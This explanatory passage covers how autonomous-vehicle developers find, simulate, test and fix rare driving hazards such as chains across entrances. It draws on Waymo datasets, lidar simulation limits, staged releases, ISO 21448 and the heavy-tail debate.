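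Xu, Lin and colleagues of Waymo describe a public collection of 4,021 rare driving scenes in *WOD-E2E* (2025). To measure how rare such scenes are, they ran their search on 6,391,012 miles of driving:

1. Rules based on automatic labels, together with a language model, picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%.
2. People reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, which left 0.03% of the total.

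The often-quoted figure of 0.03% therefore covers all kinds of rare scene combined, from cyclists losing control to flooded roads. A single kind, such as a chain across an entrance, could be far rarer. The figure also includes only the scenes the search found. Many of the search rules rely on detection and mapping software, so if that software missed a chain, the search could miss the scene too.

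The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of Waymo's collection averaged about 93, and the collection as a whole scored well above the others. The comparison is useful, but the scores are a language model's estimates of how unusual the scenes are, not measurements of how often cars meet them.

The 11 categories cover construction and debris, among other things, but the published search criteria don't include chains or gates. The collection also has camera images but no lidar data, so outside researchers can't use it to test how lidar helps with thin barriers.

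Its scoring is also poorly suited to chains. Reviewers rate three possible paths for the car, and a model gets the full rating if its path stays close enough to a highly rated one. For a car starting at 5 mph, the formula allows about 2.2 m of error along the path after three seconds and 3.9 m after five. If the best path stops 1 m short of a chain, a model that drives 1 m past the chain can get the same score.

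Training on the collection raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10 on Waymo's internal set of rare scenes. The gain is small, although the paper does not break it down by type of scene. *HERMES* (2026) has since added descriptions of the rare events to the training and validation scenes, which may help models learn more from those scenes.

### Staged and simulated chains

If the search finds too few chains, a developer can hang some in a private lot and record them. Five thicknesses, four colours, three heights, four kinds of light and three speeds make 720 combinations, which a crew could record in 24 hours of driving at two minutes each. The sensor data are real, but the background never changes, so a network could learn to recognise the lot instead of the chain.

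Inserting artificial chains into recorded scenes gives more varied backgrounds:

1. The software picks a recording of a car turning into an open entrance.
2. It places a 3D model of a chain between two posts and gives it a realistic sag.
3. It recalculates each laser beam that would hit the chain, including any light that passes beside it to the surface behind.
4. It draws the chain in the camera images with matching light, shadow and blur.
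5. It labels the chain automatically, because it already knows the chain's position.

Lidar beams are difficult to simulate accurately. A simple simulator treats each beam as a line with no width, which either hits the chain or misses it. With the lidar from the earlier example, such a line would hit a 2 cm chain at 30 m in about 19% of scans and return a full-strength echo. A real beam is 66 mm wide at that distance, so part of a beam would touch the chain in about 82% of scans, but the echo would often be weak.

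A network trained on the simple simulator would therefore learn from occasional bright points, but the real lidar returns frequent faint ones, and its filters may delete some of them. To check a simulator, engineers could set up a chain, record lidar data while driving toward it, simulate the same approach, and compare the number and brightness of the points at each distance.

Even crude artificial objects can help. Li and colleagues' bumps in the road did, but the objects in their tests did not look much like chains.

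Generative models create the scene itself. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D environments. The World Model produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene by writing a description, altering the road layout or changing the driving. It can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation, so a property owner's video of a chain across an entrance might be enough to recreate the entrance.

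Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a tumbleweed the size of a car, but no chains or gates. The company gives no measurements of how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar. An elephant returns thousands of lidar points, so small errors in its surface hardly matter, but an error of a few centimetres can determine whether a chain returns any points at all. The model learned about the world mainly from video before it learned to produce lidar data, so it may generate a convincing picture of a chain with unrealistic laser reflections.

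Simulation is more useful for testing what the car does next. In a plain replay, nothing responds when the new software brakes earlier than the old. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car. Even for a chain, which does not react, the simulator has to change the sensor data as the car slows down. Reactions matter much more at a parking gate, because the arm may drop after the vehicle ahead has passed.

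### Testing and releasing the new version

After retraining, engineers run regression tests to check that the new version still handles everything the old one did. To test whether it stops for chains, they need chained entrances that were not used in training. If it stops for all of 60 different chains, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar ones. They also need thousands of clear entrances to check that the car does not stop for shadows or hanging branches.

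An old test set may not show whether a fix worked. When Haussmann and colleagues tested their improved night-time networks on their original test images, the scores hardly changed. Those images included too few night scenes with people or bicycles to show either the original weakness or the improvement.

Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, according to *Safe to Deploy* (2025). A company can then install the new version on a few cars before the rest of its fleet. The release that Waymo credits with reducing collisions with chains and gates took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet.

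A staged release can reveal common problems quickly, but it is a poor way to confirm that a rare one has been fixed. The fleet drove about two million miles a week in 2025, so a tenth of the cars running the new version would cover about 200,000. If that version added one false stop every 10,000 miles, those cars would make 20 extra false stops in a week. But at the estimated rate before the repair, 0.2 chain collisions per million miles, they would hit a chain only about once in 25 weeks even if the repair did nothing.

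### Repairs outside perception

Retraining takes time, and some repairs can protect the cars sooner.

| Repair | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the chain on the map | Every car knows about it before it arrives | The map is wrong again when the owner moves the chain |
| Avoid certain entrances | Works even if the software cannot detect chains | Passengers walk farther, and cars lose access to open lots |
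| Approach entrances more slowly | Gives the sensors more time and reduces damage | Delays every visit, including those with no chain |
| Ask a remote assistant | A person can usually recognise a closed entrance at once | Needs staff and a connection, and the car has to know when to ask |

A map update is most useful for a chain that hangs in the same place every night. The map entry needs an expiry date, or the cars will keep avoiding an entrance after it reopens.

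Slowing from 10 to 5 mph over the last 10 m adds about two seconds to each visit and cuts the stopping distance from about 5 m to 1.7 m. That short delay is worthwhile if the software detects chains late, but slowing down cannot help if it never detects them, and the Tempe car hit its chain at only 2 mph.

The cost of remote assistance depends on how often cars request it. If each car requested help once every 100 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would make 20,000 requests. At one minute each, they would take about 330 hours, which is a week's work for eight or nine people. The assistants can also make mistakes, particularly if a thin chain is hard to see in compressed video. In its June 2024 letter, NHTSA asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote assistants' interface.

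### Known and unknown triggers in ISO 21448

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses this kind of failure in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design or specification is not good enough, a weakness it calls a functional insufficiency. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor.

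ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes a triggering condition as the specific circumstance that turns a system's weakness, or insufficiency, into dangerous behaviour. For example, if a filter deletes thin groups of lidar points, the filter is the insufficiency and a taut chain across an entrance is the triggering condition.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A collision with a chain is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone at the company thinks of it or a car hits one. The developer then has to evaluate the risk explicitly. It can change the system, restrict its use or hand over control, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

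Developers can't test unknown scenarios individually, so they have to show by statistical testing that the combined risk from all of them is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard does not set a numerical limit, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that it suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk. After release, the developer has to keep monitoring whether the original risk estimate was accurate, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

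Passing every test on a list cannot show that no unknown triggers remain, because the list contains only conditions that somebody has thought of or met. The history of incidents gives a better indication. The Good–Turing formula, from statistics, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all incidents

If a company has recorded 200 incidents and 30 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be a new kind is about 15%. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the kinds, and it omits contacts that nobody noticed. The contact in Phoenix could easily have been one of these. Even an estimate of zero would not prove that no new kinds remain.

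Even if a developer declares closed lots outside the system's operating limits, the car still has to recognise the chain to stay out of one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that something must keep the car within those limits, and in a driverless car that is normally the automated system.

### Whether the long tail runs out

Developers argue that a whole fleet can learn from one car's mistake. A person who hits a chain may be more careful afterwards, but other drivers don't benefit. Waymo (2023) says its software can learn from road events across the fleet, and a new release can give every car the same fix within weeks. This is an advantage if the company notices the event and the fix works.

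Critics reply that there may be too many rare hazards to find one at a time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown triggering events may be economically infeasible if such events have a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up a substantial share of the risk.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual barrier, and the fleet meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Together they cause one problem every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, which takes about a year at two million miles a week, the fleet will have met about 632 kinds. Even if the company notices every one and permanently fixes how its cars handle it, the other 368 will still cause a problem about every 270,000 miles, so the rate will have fallen by less than two-thirds.

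A new city can add kinds of barrier that the fleet has not encountered. Jiang and colleagues applied their rareness measure to vehicles recorded in Kirkland, a separate area with mostly rainy weather, and those vehicles scored as rarer than the ones in the ordinary test recordings. Rain may explain part of the difference, but it also affects barriers.

New hazards also turn up in places where a company already operates. In 2025, NHTSA investigated Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm and the crossing arm at its front. Training a car on chains and parking gates would not necessarily train it to stop for those arms.

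The critics' argument is weaker if one repair covers many kinds of barrier. Software that learns to stop for any thin object across an entrance may handle ropes, cables and plastic tape without having encountered each one. A company could test this by counting the new kinds of failure in its first million miles in each new city. If that number falls from one city to the next, earlier repairs are preventing new kinds of failure. No developer has published such a count.
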